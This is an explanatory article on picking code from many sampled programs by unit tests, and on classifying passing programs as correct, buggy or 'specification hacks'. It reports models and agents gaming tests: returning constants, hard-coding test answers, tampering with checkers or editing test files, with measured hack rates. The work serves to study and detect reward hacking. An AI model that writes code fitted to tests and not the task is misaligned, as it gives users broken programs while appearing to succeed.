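# Specification hacks in code found by sampling many programs and keeping those that pass the tests, and whether they can be detected

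## How programs are sampled in bulk and filtered by tests

Repeated sampling is a method of getting a working program from a language model. The model writes many programs for the same task, a computer runs each one on a set of tests, and only the programs that pass are kept. The method suits code because running a program takes little compute, and because a model that fails at a hard task 999 times in 1,000 may still get it right once. Its weakness is that the tests cover a limited number of inputs, so a program can give the right output on all of them and still be wrong. The cause may be an ordinary bug that the tests miss, or a *specification hack*, which is code fitted to the tests or the checker instead of the task.

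### From a task description to one program

The procedure starts from a task description in plain language. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reproduces a typical one from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The task gives two strings of letters, *s* and *t*. Someone types *s* one character at a time but may press Backspace in place of any keystroke, and the program has to decide whether this can produce *t*. The description includes an example with four pairs of strings and their correct answers (YES, NO, NO, YES).

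The language model that writes the programs, the *generator*, receives this text as its prompt. It assigns a probability to every token (a word fragment or symbol) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the program ends. *Temperature* controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ it draws that token with probability

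$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the model samples tokens with its own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens, and near zero the model writes almost the same program every time, so sampling a thousand programs would be pointless. Higher temperatures produce more variety but also more nonsense. Each complete program sampled is a *candidate program*, and $n$ is the number of candidates.

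The same probabilities also give a program's *likelihood*, the probability that the model would write exactly this text. For a program $x$ of $m$ tokens and a task description $d$,

$$\log p(x \mid d) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(x_t \mid d, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The total likelihood is tiny for almost any program, even an ordinary one. If each of 150 tokens had a 90% chance, the whole program would have a likelihood of about one in seven million. Dividing the sum by $m$ gives a log-probability per token, which makes programs of different lengths easier to compare.

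A *unit test* for a task like this pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. After sampling, a script runs each candidate on the input, usually under a time limit, and compares its output with the expected one. The *filter tests* are the unit tests used to choose which candidates to keep. A candidate that passes all of them is a *passing program*, and the rest are discarded. *Held-out tests* cover the same task but are not used to write or choose programs, so they can catch a passing program that works only on the inputs in the filter tests.

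Often many programs pass and the user wants one. The simplest rule is to take any of them. *Best-of-n* is the more general idea: draw $n$ candidates, score each one, return the one with the highest score. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) gives a version for code in which the score of candidate $C_i$ is the number of tests it passes,

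$$S(C_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(C_i, I_j) = O_j\right],$$

where $I_j$ and $O_j$ are the input and expected output of test $j$, and the indicator is 1 when the program's output matches and 0 when it does not. (In that version a model writes the $K$ tests too.) Strict filtering is the case where only a perfect score will do.

How good such a system is depends on two quantities, which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate is right. Precision is how often the system can tell which one. For code, coverage goes by the name pass@k, and there is a standard way to estimate it: draw $N$ candidates for a task, count the $C$ that pass, and work out the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains at least one of them,

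$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k},$$

averaged over tasks. With 10 passing programs among 10,000, a random 1,000 would include one about 65% of the time. The formula takes the tests at their word. Brown and colleagues treat precision as settled wherever automatic tests exist, though they also warn that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can let wrong programs through.

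The kind of model that generates the programs also matters. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of human text and code. Most models in use have had further training, some of which directly rewards passing tests. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller of their two models with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), in which a program earned 1 for full credit on the tests and 0 for anything less. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* describes similar training on real coding tasks, aimed at producing code that closely mirrors human style and a model that keeps running tests until they pass. These two aims could in principle conflict.

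### Two set-ups from 2022 and 2024

Li and colleagues pre-trained AlphaCode, the older of the two, on 715 GB of public code from GitHub, then fine-tuned it on CodeContests, a dataset of contest problems with correct and incorrect human solutions. For each new problem, they sampled up to a million candidate programs. To vary them, they requested half in Python and half in C++ and put random topic tags and difficulty ratings at the top of the prompts. Every prompt also stated that the solution was correct, because the model had been trained on solutions labelled as correct or incorrect. They sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which gave more random output than that value normally would because a fine-tuning technique had already flattened the model's probabilities at sampling time.

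The first filter used the example tests in the problem statement, on average fewer than two per problem. With the largest model, 0.73% of candidates passed, or about 7,300 out of a million. The share varied greatly between problems, and for roughly one problem in ten no candidate passed. Contests penalise wrong submissions, and Li and colleagues limited themselves to 10 per problem, so they had to narrow the candidates further. They trained another model to produce new test inputs, without the correct outputs. They ran the surviving programs on these inputs, clustered programs with identical outputs, and submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster. That order worked best, perhaps because correct programs tend to behave alike and there are many ways to be wrong. Whether a submission counted depended on hidden tests that had not been used until then. Over ten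 simulated Codeforces contests, AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3% of participants.

Brown and colleagues used a simpler set-up to test what sampling alone could do. They drew 10,000 candidate Python programs for each of 140 CodeContests problems, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which cuts off the least likely tokens at each step. Each prompt contained two solved problems from the training set as demonstrations, followed by the new problem and its example tests. The attempts were independent and used the same settings. They tried small and large models, including the same Llama-3 model with and without further training. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one candidate and 7.1% with 10,000.

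A second coding experiment used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues. For each issue, the model has to edit an existing codebase, and the repository's test suite checks the result. Each sample was a whole session in which the model looked through the files and made its edit. The experiment included 250 sessions per issue at a temperature of 1.6, chosen by trying four values on 50 issues. The share of issues solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

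Neither experiment clustered the candidates or limited submissions. A problem counted as solved once any candidate passed, and on CodeContests a candidate had to pass every test in the dataset, whether example, hidden or machine-generated. This is a much stronger filter than AlphaCode's first filtering step, but it left no tests for checking the programs that passed.

Both set-ups are now dated, and some later contest systems draw fewer candidates and make more use of test results. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) drew 10,000 candidates per subtask from one model for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It then got a higher score on the same problems with 1,024 candidates per problem from the model's successor, o3, which ran and revised its own code. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) still drew 5,000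 candidates per subtask in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. In 2026 Ficek and colleagues introduced GenCorrect, which runs for up to five rounds. In each round it draws at most 200 candidates, submits 10 of them, and uses their scores in the next round. A system they adapted from this work scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI 2026 problems, against 498.27 for the best human contestant.

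### What the generator knows about the tests

These systems differ in how much information about the tests is available when the programs are written. This matters for hacking because a program written without any such information can hardly be tailored to the tests, except by luck.

In the *unseen-tests* setting, the generator writes its program in one pass from the task description, and the filter tests are used only afterwards. The generator can then produce a hack almost only by luck, although it may have memorised the tests if they were public before training. Li and colleagues guarded against this by using only training data that was online by 14 July 2021 and evaluation problems that appeared later.

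In the *visible-tests* setting, the prompt includes some or all of the tests used for filtering. The generator still writes each program once and gets no feedback on it, but it could copy the expected answers into the code. AlphaCode's first filtering step belongs to this setting because it used the example tests, which are part of the full problem statement given to the model. The hidden tests used for the final verdict were not in the prompt. The same batch of programs can therefore fall under either setting, depending on which tests define "passing", and any count of wrong programs needs to specify which tests it used. The CodeContests runs in *Large Language Monkeys* are also mixed, because the prompt asked for code that passes the example tests but most of the tests used for filtering were hidden from the model.

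In the *test-feedback* setting, by contrast, the generator repeatedly edits its program after learning how earlier versions performed. Systems differ in how much feedback they provide. GenCorrect returns only earlier programs and a score for each subtask. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a contest system that gives the model its past submissions and the judge's verdict on each, for up to 50 rounds of 40 candidates. A system from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab has the model write a test script alongside each codebase edit and revise both for up to eight rounds, in 10 separate runs per issue.

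In evolutionary search, a program keeps an archive of the best candidates so far and prompts the model to change them, and the scores decide which candidates become parents for the next batch. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared this with independent sampling. Each evolutionary method got 40 runs of 200 steps per task, and independent sampling got 8,000 programs written from the task description alone. One evolutionary step used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for a fresh sample, because the prompt has to include the current program and part of the archive. For hacking, the relevant difference is that independent sampling applies the tests only once, at the end, while search with feedback applies them in every round, so a trick that scores well early on becomes material for later candidates.

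### Two expectations about what sampling turns up

Someone looking at a batch of passing programs could reason in either of two ways about what is in it.

Filtering only removes programs, so every program in the batch was written by a model of human code. Li and colleagues say they pre-train on GitHub because the resulting model "can reasonably represent the space of human coding", which shrinks the space to search. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) makes the related point that selection cannot produce anything that the sampled candidates don't contain. On this view, even a program that appeared once in a million samples should look like something a person might have written, and its mistakes should mostly be the kind people make. The argument is strongest for a base model that never saw the tests. It is weaker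 if the model was further trained with rewards for passing tests, or if the prompt contains a partly successful trick to build on.

The other line of argument starts from the tests, which accept any program that gives the expected outputs. In the Backspace task, a program that ignores its input and prints YES, NO, NO, YES passes the example test just as a correct solution does. If the generator writes such a program once in 10,000 draws on average, then 10,000 draws have a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a million draws almost certainly contain one. Oved and colleagues say that taking the maximum over many runs is how one finds the exploits. In their example, an evolutionary search on a scheduling task, the top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling 3 of 300 transactions. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) lists hard-coded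 expected outputs as a risk of the same kind of search, and considers the risk worse where the model can inspect and change the scoring code.

The two expectations differ most on hard tasks. If correct programs are very rare there, the first implies that few programs will pass and that most of those will be honest attempts, some with bugs, while the second implies that hacks will make up much of what passes. They differ less than they seem to about what hacks look like. People also write stubs that return canned answers, and such code is presumably in the training data, so a hack could look like ordinary code.

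## Sorting passing programs into correct, buggy and hacked

The share of hacks found in a batch of passing programs depends partly on what counts as a hack. Two people can read the same programs and report different numbers because one person counts constants and rough heuristics as hacks and the other doesn't. Asking the same two questions about each program, always in the same order, can remove much of that disagreement.

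1. Does the program break a requirement that the specification states? If it doesn't, the program is correct, however strange the code looks.
2. If it does, does the failure come from code tied to particular test inputs, to particular expected outputs or to the checker? If so, the program is a specification hack. If not, it has an ordinary bug.

Answering the first question requires an input on which the program demonstrably goes wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to look for such inputs in programs that have already passed a benchmark's tests. One agent splits the task description into separate requirements and writes new tests for the ones the program may break. A new test counts against the program only if it checks something the description requires, the benchmark's reference solution passes it, and the program fails it. A second agent then compares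 each test with the description alone and rejects any that require behaviour the description doesn't specify. Without this check, a program could fail simply for differing from the reference solution. Where no reference exists, a slow but simple program can often supply the right answers for small inputs.

For the second question, the auditing agent uses a checklist to look for values in the code that match values in the tests, branches keyed to the exact test inputs, code that detects when it is being tested, and tampering with the test machinery. It also looks for code that reports the expected error regardless of what went wrong, and for programs in which only the functions the tests call work. The agent can use a record of how the model wrote the program to support a finding, but not as the only evidence. To confirm special-casing, it changes the special-cased input slightly and runs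 the program again. If the agent still can't tell whether the program is a hack or an incomplete attempt, it gives the weaker verdict, an incomplete attempt.

### Six passing programs for one task

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows a model's answer to a short exercise from HumanEval, a set of Python problems. The task is to find the largest number smaller than *n* that divides *n* evenly. The model could see two tests, with inputs 3 and 7, and the correct output for both is 1. Suppose the specification also requires the program to handle any *n* from 2 to 10<sup>12</sup> within one second. Quite different programs pass the two tests because both inputs are prime.

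| Program | What the code does | *n* = 8 (answer 4) | *n* = 9 (answer 3) | A prime near 10<sup>12</sup> (answer 1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Finds the smallest divisor *p* > 1 with *p*² ≤ *n* and returns *n*/*p*, or 1 if there is none | 4 | 3 | 1 | Correct |
| Missed edge case | Does the same with *p*² < *n* | 4 | 1 | 1 | Ordinary bug |
| Too slow | Tries *n* − 1, *n* − 2 and so on until one divides *n* | 4 | 3 | Runs out of time | Ordinary bug |
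| Constant | Always returns 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Hack |
| Table of test answers | Returns 1 for 3, 1 for 7 and 0 for anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | Hack |
| Checker exploit | Interferes with the comparison between its output and the expected one | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Hack |

The slow program is a false positive only because the specification has a time limit. Without one it would be correct.

The edge-case program and the constant program both return 1 for the input 9, so we can't distinguish them by that wrong output alone, but we can by their code. The edge-case program uses a working method with one wrong comparison sign, and nothing in it is based on the tests. The constant program ignores its input and always returns 1, which is the correct answer in both tests.

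The choice of altered input matters too. Changing 7 to 5 doesn't expose the constant program, because 5 is also prime. Changing 7 to 8 exposes both the constant program and the table, but the edge-case program still answers correctly. Changing 7 to 9 would make the edge-case program fail as well. So a failure on an altered input can confirm a suspicion raised by reading the code, but it can't identify a hack by itself.

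Only the constant program is real model output. Khalifa and colleagues found it in the output of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after reinforcement learning, with a comment that it overrode the implementation to make the test pass. Without the comment, and from a model that had never seen the tests, the same line might be only a guess. It should still get the same label, since otherwise two people looking at the same code could disagree. Constants are worth tagging separately, though, so that anyone who regards them as guesses can subtract them.

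### Hard cases

A program that looks up the number of days in a month of a non-leap year from a list of twelve values is correct, even though it hardcodes every answer, because the list covers the whole domain. If one of the twelve values is wrong, the program has an ordinary bug. A lookup table is a hack when it covers the tested inputs but gives no sensible output for the rest. The checklist from Yao and colleagues makes a related exception for values required by the specification, such as the exact wording of an error message.

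Base cases can also look like special-casing. A factorial function often begins by returning 1 for the input 0, which is also a likely test input. Testing a few nearby inputs tells the two apart, since a real factorial function gets 1, 2 and 3 right too. *SIMHACK* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of when hacking takes over during training, shows a program for a grid-colouring task that returns stored answers for grids of 1 by 1, 1 by 2 and 5 by 5 (580,986 for the last) and 0 for every other size. The two smallest grids could be base cases, but a 5 by 5 grid doesn't need to be one, and the program has no general method that would use them.

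Heuristics that work on most inputs are harder to classify. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents hard contest problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests. They classed heuristics separately, between hacks and honest attempts. One such heuristic searches exhaustively on small inputs and returns a fixed value on large ones. For Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, they found hard-coded answers on 2.1% of the 145 problems with clear specifications and heuristics on 20.7%, so the hacking rate is about 2% if heuristics are excluded and about 23% if they are counted as hacks.

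One workable way to separate bugs from hacks is to ask whether the shortcut would make sense to someone who had never seen the tests. If so, the program has an ordinary bug, but if a cut-off or default value makes sense only because of the particular tests, it is a hack. People will still disagree about some of these programs, so it helps to count heuristics separately, which lets others recalculate the totals, and to write down the thresholds used for judging. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, had two language models judge the same runs. They agreed closely overall, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but kappa fell to 0.52 on one family of tasks because the judges used different thresholds for noise.

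When the specification leaves the required behaviour open, a program can't be clearly judged correct or incorrect. In one task that Yao and colleagues examined, a monitoring tool has to declare a failed service recovered after a set number of consecutive successful checks, and report its counters at that moment. The description doesn't say whether the success counter resets to zero before or after the report. The reference solution reports 0, and all seven audited programs reported the completed streak of 2, but both outputs are reasonable. Programs like these need a fourth label, "specification unclear", and should not be counted as false positives. The same applies to problems where the checker accepts only one of several valid outputs, which Gabor and colleagues classify separately as ambiguous.

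Yao and colleagues use a voting rule for such cases. If the description explicitly states a requirement, any program that breaks it fails. If the requirement is only implied and more than half of the models ignored it, they blame the description instead of the programs. This rule is practical but, as they recognise, lenient. Models may ignore a requirement they could have inferred, because training on tests does not reward behaviour that no test checks.

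Unclear specifications can affect many verdicts. On three benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also ran a version of their audit that saves work by reusing tests written for one program on other programs for the same task. It rejected 1,863 programs, and the full audit agreed on only 49.2% of them. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague descriptions. So on large software tasks, two people may disagree about whether a program is correct before they consider whether it is a hack.

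The last hard case is a correct program that also contains a hack. *X-Coder* (2026) describes one that has the sample answers hard-coded next to a correct general algorithm. By the first question this program is correct, so the leftover code should be noted but the program should not be labeled a hack. A simple check is to delete the suspicious branch and rerun the tests. If the program still passes and still does what the specification asks, the branch was unnecessary. If the program now fails a filter test, it had passed only because of the branch, and it is a hack even if most of it is an honest attempt. If it passes the filter tests but fails on other inputs, both with and without the branch, it has an ordinary bug.

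### How published rules differ

Khalifa and colleagues use two different rules to identify hacks. Their main testbed is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can rewrite both. A wrong answer that passes counts as hacking without further inspection, because it can pass only if the model changed a file.

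That reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary programming tasks. For HumanEval and LeetCode problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the model up to three tests and hid the others. They write that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". In one of their counterexamples, the program should turn an array into a sequence that starts at 1 and in which neighbours differ by at most 1. It sorts the array and caps each element correctly but never sets the first element to 1. All three visible tests contain a 1, so they don't reveal the mistake. Any measure based on the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests has the same problem, because bugs widen that gap too.

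They therefore used another model, GPT-5-nano, to check the code. It flags programs that copy specific values from the visible tests or return hard-coded values that would not work in general. Its agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the dataset and which model wrote the programs. By this rule, hacks made up 41% of the passing HumanEval programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training on the puzzle, up from 4% before.

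Deng and colleagues classify each program as a hack, correct or other. "Other" includes programs with ordinary bugs, programs that don't run and programs that time out, so the slow divisor program would be in this class. In one of their two set-ups, the prompt shows example tests and asks for the most minimalist code. A hack in this set-up is a program that passes every example test but no held-out tests.

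This rule gives the same result every time because nobody has to read any code. But it can misclassify programs in both directions. The constant divisor program gives the correct answer for every prime, so one prime among the held-out tests would move it from "hack" to "other". A genuine attempt at the problem that fails every held-out test, meanwhile, counts as a hack. One of the programs that Deng and colleagues present as a harmful shortcut reverses each string in a list and joins them in reverse order. It contains no value from any test, and I expect most readers would see it as a failed attempt.

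Deng and colleagues note that, among programs that pass only the examples, incorrect implementations are relatively common and clear hard-coding is much rarer, although hard-coding comes to dominate as training goes on.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each attempt two labels. The first records whether the final code or tests contain a shortcut. The second records whether the shortcut worked, meaning the attempt passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. In 150 cases where the model could not edit the tests, the code contained a shortcut but still passed the hidden tests. Human auditors, with some help from a language model, checked 305 attempts and agreed with the final labels 97.0% of the time.

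### Whether intent should count

Code is weak evidence of why a model wrote it. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, a program had to move readers' notes between records and report how many moves failed because of a conflict. The audited program always reported one failure, and the only relevant test had one conflict. Yao and colleagues showed with further tests that the program mishandles other cases, and they discuss it under the heading of reward hacking. But the example in the task description includes the phrase "one failure", so a misreading could have produced the same line. They make no claim about the model's intent, in keeping with their checklist's instruction to "label mechanisms, not motives".

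There is a case for considering intent, because someone deciding whether to trust or retrain the generator has reason to care about a failed trick as much as a successful one. Jiang and colleagues argue that training should discourage both. Deng and colleagues go further in their other set-up, where the model can write its own test function. They count a working program as a hack if that function is harmful, because they take this to show an intent to hack. But their definition of "harmful" includes any function strictly weaker than the full test suite, and a model could easily write one by mistake.

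Even a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show its motives. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), judges decided whether the reasoning behind confirmed hacks was open about the hack or deceptive. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator on 87.3% of 150 cases (kappa 0.70). Agreement about motives would presumably be worse with only the code to go on. Someone choosing which programs to use only needs to know how they work, because a table of test answers fails on new inputs whatever led the model to write it.

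### What the rate is a share of

Even with settled labels, the same programs can produce very different hacking rates, depending on which programs are counted. Khalifa and colleagues divide the number of hacks by the number of programs that pass the visible tests. They argue that a program that fails those tests has not exploited them, and that a model too weak to pass any would otherwise appear never to hack. This rate leaves out attempted hacks that fail the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues found that of the three programs in which Claude Code hard-coded answers on clearly specified problems, two failed even those tests.

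| Source and what it counts | Share of all programs | Share of passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| *X-Coder*, programs containing a hack pattern | 60 of 700 (8.6%) | 1 of 566 (0.18%) |
| Gabor and colleagues, Claude Code, hard-coding only | 3 of 145 (2.1%) | 1 of 70 (1.4%) |
| Gabor and colleagues, Claude Code, hard-coding and heuristics | 33 of 145 (22.8%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Yao and colleagues, false positives of every kind | 1,545 of 8,862 (17.4%) | 1,545 of 4,487 (34.4%) |

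Counting only passing programs lowers the rate in the first three rows and raises it in the last. In the first three, some of the hacks are in failing programs, so they drop out of the numerator. In the last, Yao and colleagues audited only passing programs, so the numerator stays the same while the denominator shrinks. The 34.4% in that row counts missed requirements of every sort, so it is not a hacking rate.

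The choice of filter tests especially affects the *X-Coder* figures. "Passing" there includes hidden tests, and 59 of the 60 programs with a hack pattern failed all of the hidden tests. Most of the 60 had memorised the sample inputs and outputs, so a filter using only the samples might have let many of them through. The one that passed is the program with the correct general algorithm, so none of the 566 is a specification hack.

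For a batch of passing programs, the useful denominator is the size of the batch. If $H$ of the $P$ passing programs are hacks and the model wrote $N$ candidates in all, then

$$\frac{H}{N} = \frac{H}{P} \times \frac{P}{N}.$$

On average, 0.73% of AlphaCode's candidate programs pass the example tests, or about 73 in every 10,000. If one in ten of those were a hack, only about 7 of the 10,000 candidates would be passing hacks.

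## How the share of hacks changes with the number of samples

Drawing 10,000 candidates instead of 10 multiplies the expected number of both hacks and correct programs by 1,000, so for a single task the probability that a returned program is a hack stays the same. Over a set of tasks, this probability can rise, because the extra candidates mostly add passing programs for hard tasks, where hacks may outnumber correct programs. If programs are selected by a graded score such as speed, the probability can change even for a single task, because one hack with a high enough score is chosen over any number of correct programs.

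### A single task with pass/fail tests

Suppose each candidate has probability $g$ of being a correct program that passes and probability $h$ of being a hack that passes, and otherwise fails. (Ordinary bugs come in below.) The system draws up to $n$ independent candidates and returns the first one that passes. For candidate number $k$ to be the returned program and a hack, the $k-1$ candidates before it must all fail and it must be a hack itself. Adding this up over all positions gives

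$$P(\text{returns a hack}) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1-g-h)^{k-1}\,h = \frac{h}{g+h}\left[1-(1-g-h)^n\right].$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the $n$ candidates passes. Dividing by it leaves the probability that the returned program is a hack, given that the system returns anything:

$$P(\text{hack} \mid \text{something passes}) = \frac{h}{g+h}.$$

The share of hacks among returned programs does not depend on the number of samples. If hacks are a tenth as common as correct programs, one in eleven returned programs is a hack, whether the system draws 20 candidates or 20 million. Picking a passing program at random instead of taking the first gives the same share, because the candidates are independent and their order is unrelated to which ones are hacks.

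Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the matching result for correct programs. In the notation used here, the probability of returning a correct program is $\frac{g}{g+h}$ times the same bracket, so it rises with $n$ towards $\frac{g}{g+h}$. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling. Sampling can therefore stop at the first pass, since later candidates can't improve the odds that the returned program is correct. In simulations on contest problems, stopping there used 5–25% less of the budget and gave about the same success rate as using all of it.

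The result needs $g$ and $h$ to be the same for every candidate, which is reasonable for independent samples from one prompt. It fails for search with test feedback, where each round builds on the last. It also fails when the system clusters passing programs by behaviour, as AlphaCode does. Clustering tends to favour correct programs, but hacks that return 0 for every unfamiliar input also behave alike, and on a hard task they could form the largest cluster.

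### Several tasks of different difficulty

Suppose an easy task has $g = 0.3$ and $h = 0.001$, and a hard one has $g = 0.0001$ and $h = 0.001$. Hacks are equally likely on both, but correct programs are 3,000 times rarer on the hard task. As a result, 0.33% of the programs returned for the easy task are hacks, compared with 91% for the hard task. These percentages don't change with $n$, but as $n$ grows, the system returns a program for the hard task more often.

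| Candidates per task | Chance of a pass, easy task | Chance of a pass, hard task | Hacks among returned programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 10% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 67% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 46% |

With one candidate per task, almost every program that passes is for the easy task, so hacks are about 0.7% of passing programs. With 10,000, the system nearly always returns a program for both tasks, so the share of hacks is the average of the two tasks' shares, 0.33% and 91%, or about 46%. The share rises because the system now returns programs for the harder task, where it usually returned nothing before, though the generator's chance of writing a hack on each task is unchanged.

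This rise appears only if the system returns one program per task. Someone who keeps every passing program from the 10,000 draws would have about 3,010 for the easy task and 11 for the hard one. About 20 of these 3,021 programs, or 0.7%, would be hacks, the same share as with a single draw. Someone who read a random selection of them would see few hacks in the easy task and learn almost nothing about the hard one. Hack counts are easier to interpret when they are reported separately for each task, or at least alongside the number of programs from each task.

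The rise also depends on hacks becoming more common relative to correct programs as tasks get harder. If $h$ fell in proportion to $g$, both tasks would have the same share of hacks, and extra samples wouldn't change it. But $h$ plausibly falls more slowly than $g$, because a program that prints the expected answers doesn't have to solve the problem, so writing it takes no more skill on a hard task than on an easy one.

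*Kevin* (2025) gives some support for this from training a model by reinforcement learning to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. In early runs, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. *Kevin* suggests that when a model can't write correct kernels, hacked ones are probably the only ones that earn a reward. This matches the hard task in the table, except that training then makes the hacks more common, whereas sampling doesn't change $h$. Gabor and colleagues found that hacking on their benchmark generally declined as agents solved more of it, but they couldn't rule out that the hacking had only moved to harder tasks.

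### Ordinary bugs as a third outcome

Let $b$ be the probability that a candidate passes but contains an ordinary bug. By the same derivation, a returned program is a hack with probability

$$\frac{h}{g+b+h},$$

and a false positive of either kind with probability $\frac{b+h}{g+b+h}$. When Khalifa and colleagues divide hacks by programs that pass the visible tests, they are estimating the first of these quantities.

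Adding bugs to the example lowers the share of hacks, because some of the returned programs are now buggy instead. Suppose $b$ is 0.01 on the easy task and 0.002 on the hard one. With one candidate per task, 3.8% of passing programs have bugs and 0.6% are hacks. With 10,000 candidates per task, 34% of returned programs have bugs, 16% are hacks and half are correct. The share of false positives rises from about one in 22 to one in two, but most of them are bugs. A false positive rate that rises with $n$ is therefore weak evidence about hacks unless someone has separated the hacks from the bugs.

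Real test suites let many such mistakes through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on unit tests with gaps, reports that the wrong programs that pass "read as honest attempts".

### The experiments of Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan

The best-known measurements of this effect come from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and the extended versions HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. They used the original tests as filter tests. They counted a program as a false positive if it passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and as correct if it passed both.

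Each model produced at least 200 samples per task for HumanEval+ and at least 50 for MBPP+. Command Light, a weak model that often had no passing samples, produced 1,000 per task for HumanEval+. All samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.8. The models ranged from CodeGen and Vicuna-7B through Code Llama and Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, so even the strongest dates from 2024.

Stroebl and colleagues dropped tasks with faulty tests, which left 150 in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+. The dropped tasks included 28 from MBPP+ on which every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. They traced this mainly to an error in the checker. But dropping tasks on this basis could also remove some on which every passing program really was wrong, so it may slightly lower the measured rate of hacks.

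The share of false positives among passing programs rose nearly linearly as models got weaker, across model families. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing programs are, the weak model can't catch up however many candidates it writes. Several models in the study fell short of a single answer from GPT-4o for this reason. This limit is the precision ceiling from the single-task formula, averaged over tasks.

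Much of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The gap between weak and strong models was wider when Stroebl and colleagues looked only at these tasks.

The false positive rate also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues note that this seems surprising, because the attempts are independent. They attribute the rise to a split in task difficulty, with a model solving some tasks on nearly every attempt and others almost never. The easy tasks drop out after a few attempts, and false positives are more likely on the hard ones that remain. The rate rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

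#### How many attempts are worth making

In another experiment, Stroebl and colleagues penalized false positives. A system makes up to $K$ attempts at a HumanEval task and returns the first program that passes the tests. It scores 1 if the program is correct, loses $C$ if it is a false positive, and scores 0 if nothing passes. Computing time does not affect the score. They set $C$ to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, reshuffled the 200 samples for each task 1,000 times, and averaged the results.

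At a cost of 4, the best limit was 5 attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At a high enough cost, it was best not to try at all. At a cost of zero, extra attempts never do harm. The best limit therefore depends heavily on how bad a wrong program is, and they don't claim to know this for any real application.

The break-even point follows from the pay-offs. If a fraction $q$ of the programs that pass on the next attempt are false positives, a passing program is worth $(1-q) - qC$ on average. This is positive only if

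$$q < \frac{1}{1+C}.$$

At $C = 4$, another attempt pays only if fewer than 20% of the programs it would return are wrong.

A small model in an appendix to the study shows how quickly a system can reach this point. It sorts tasks into easy ones, which the generator solves more than half the time, and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks were easy, with an average success rate of 87% per attempt, and 42% were hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. So on an easy task, $0.13 \times 0.25 = 3.3\%$ of candidates are false positives and 87% are correct. On a hard task, 22% are false positives and 13% are correct.

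Each failed attempt makes it more likely that the task is hard. Applying Bayes' rule to these rates gives the following figures.

| Attempt | Probability that the task is hard, given that all earlier attempts failed | False positives among programs that pass on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 62% |

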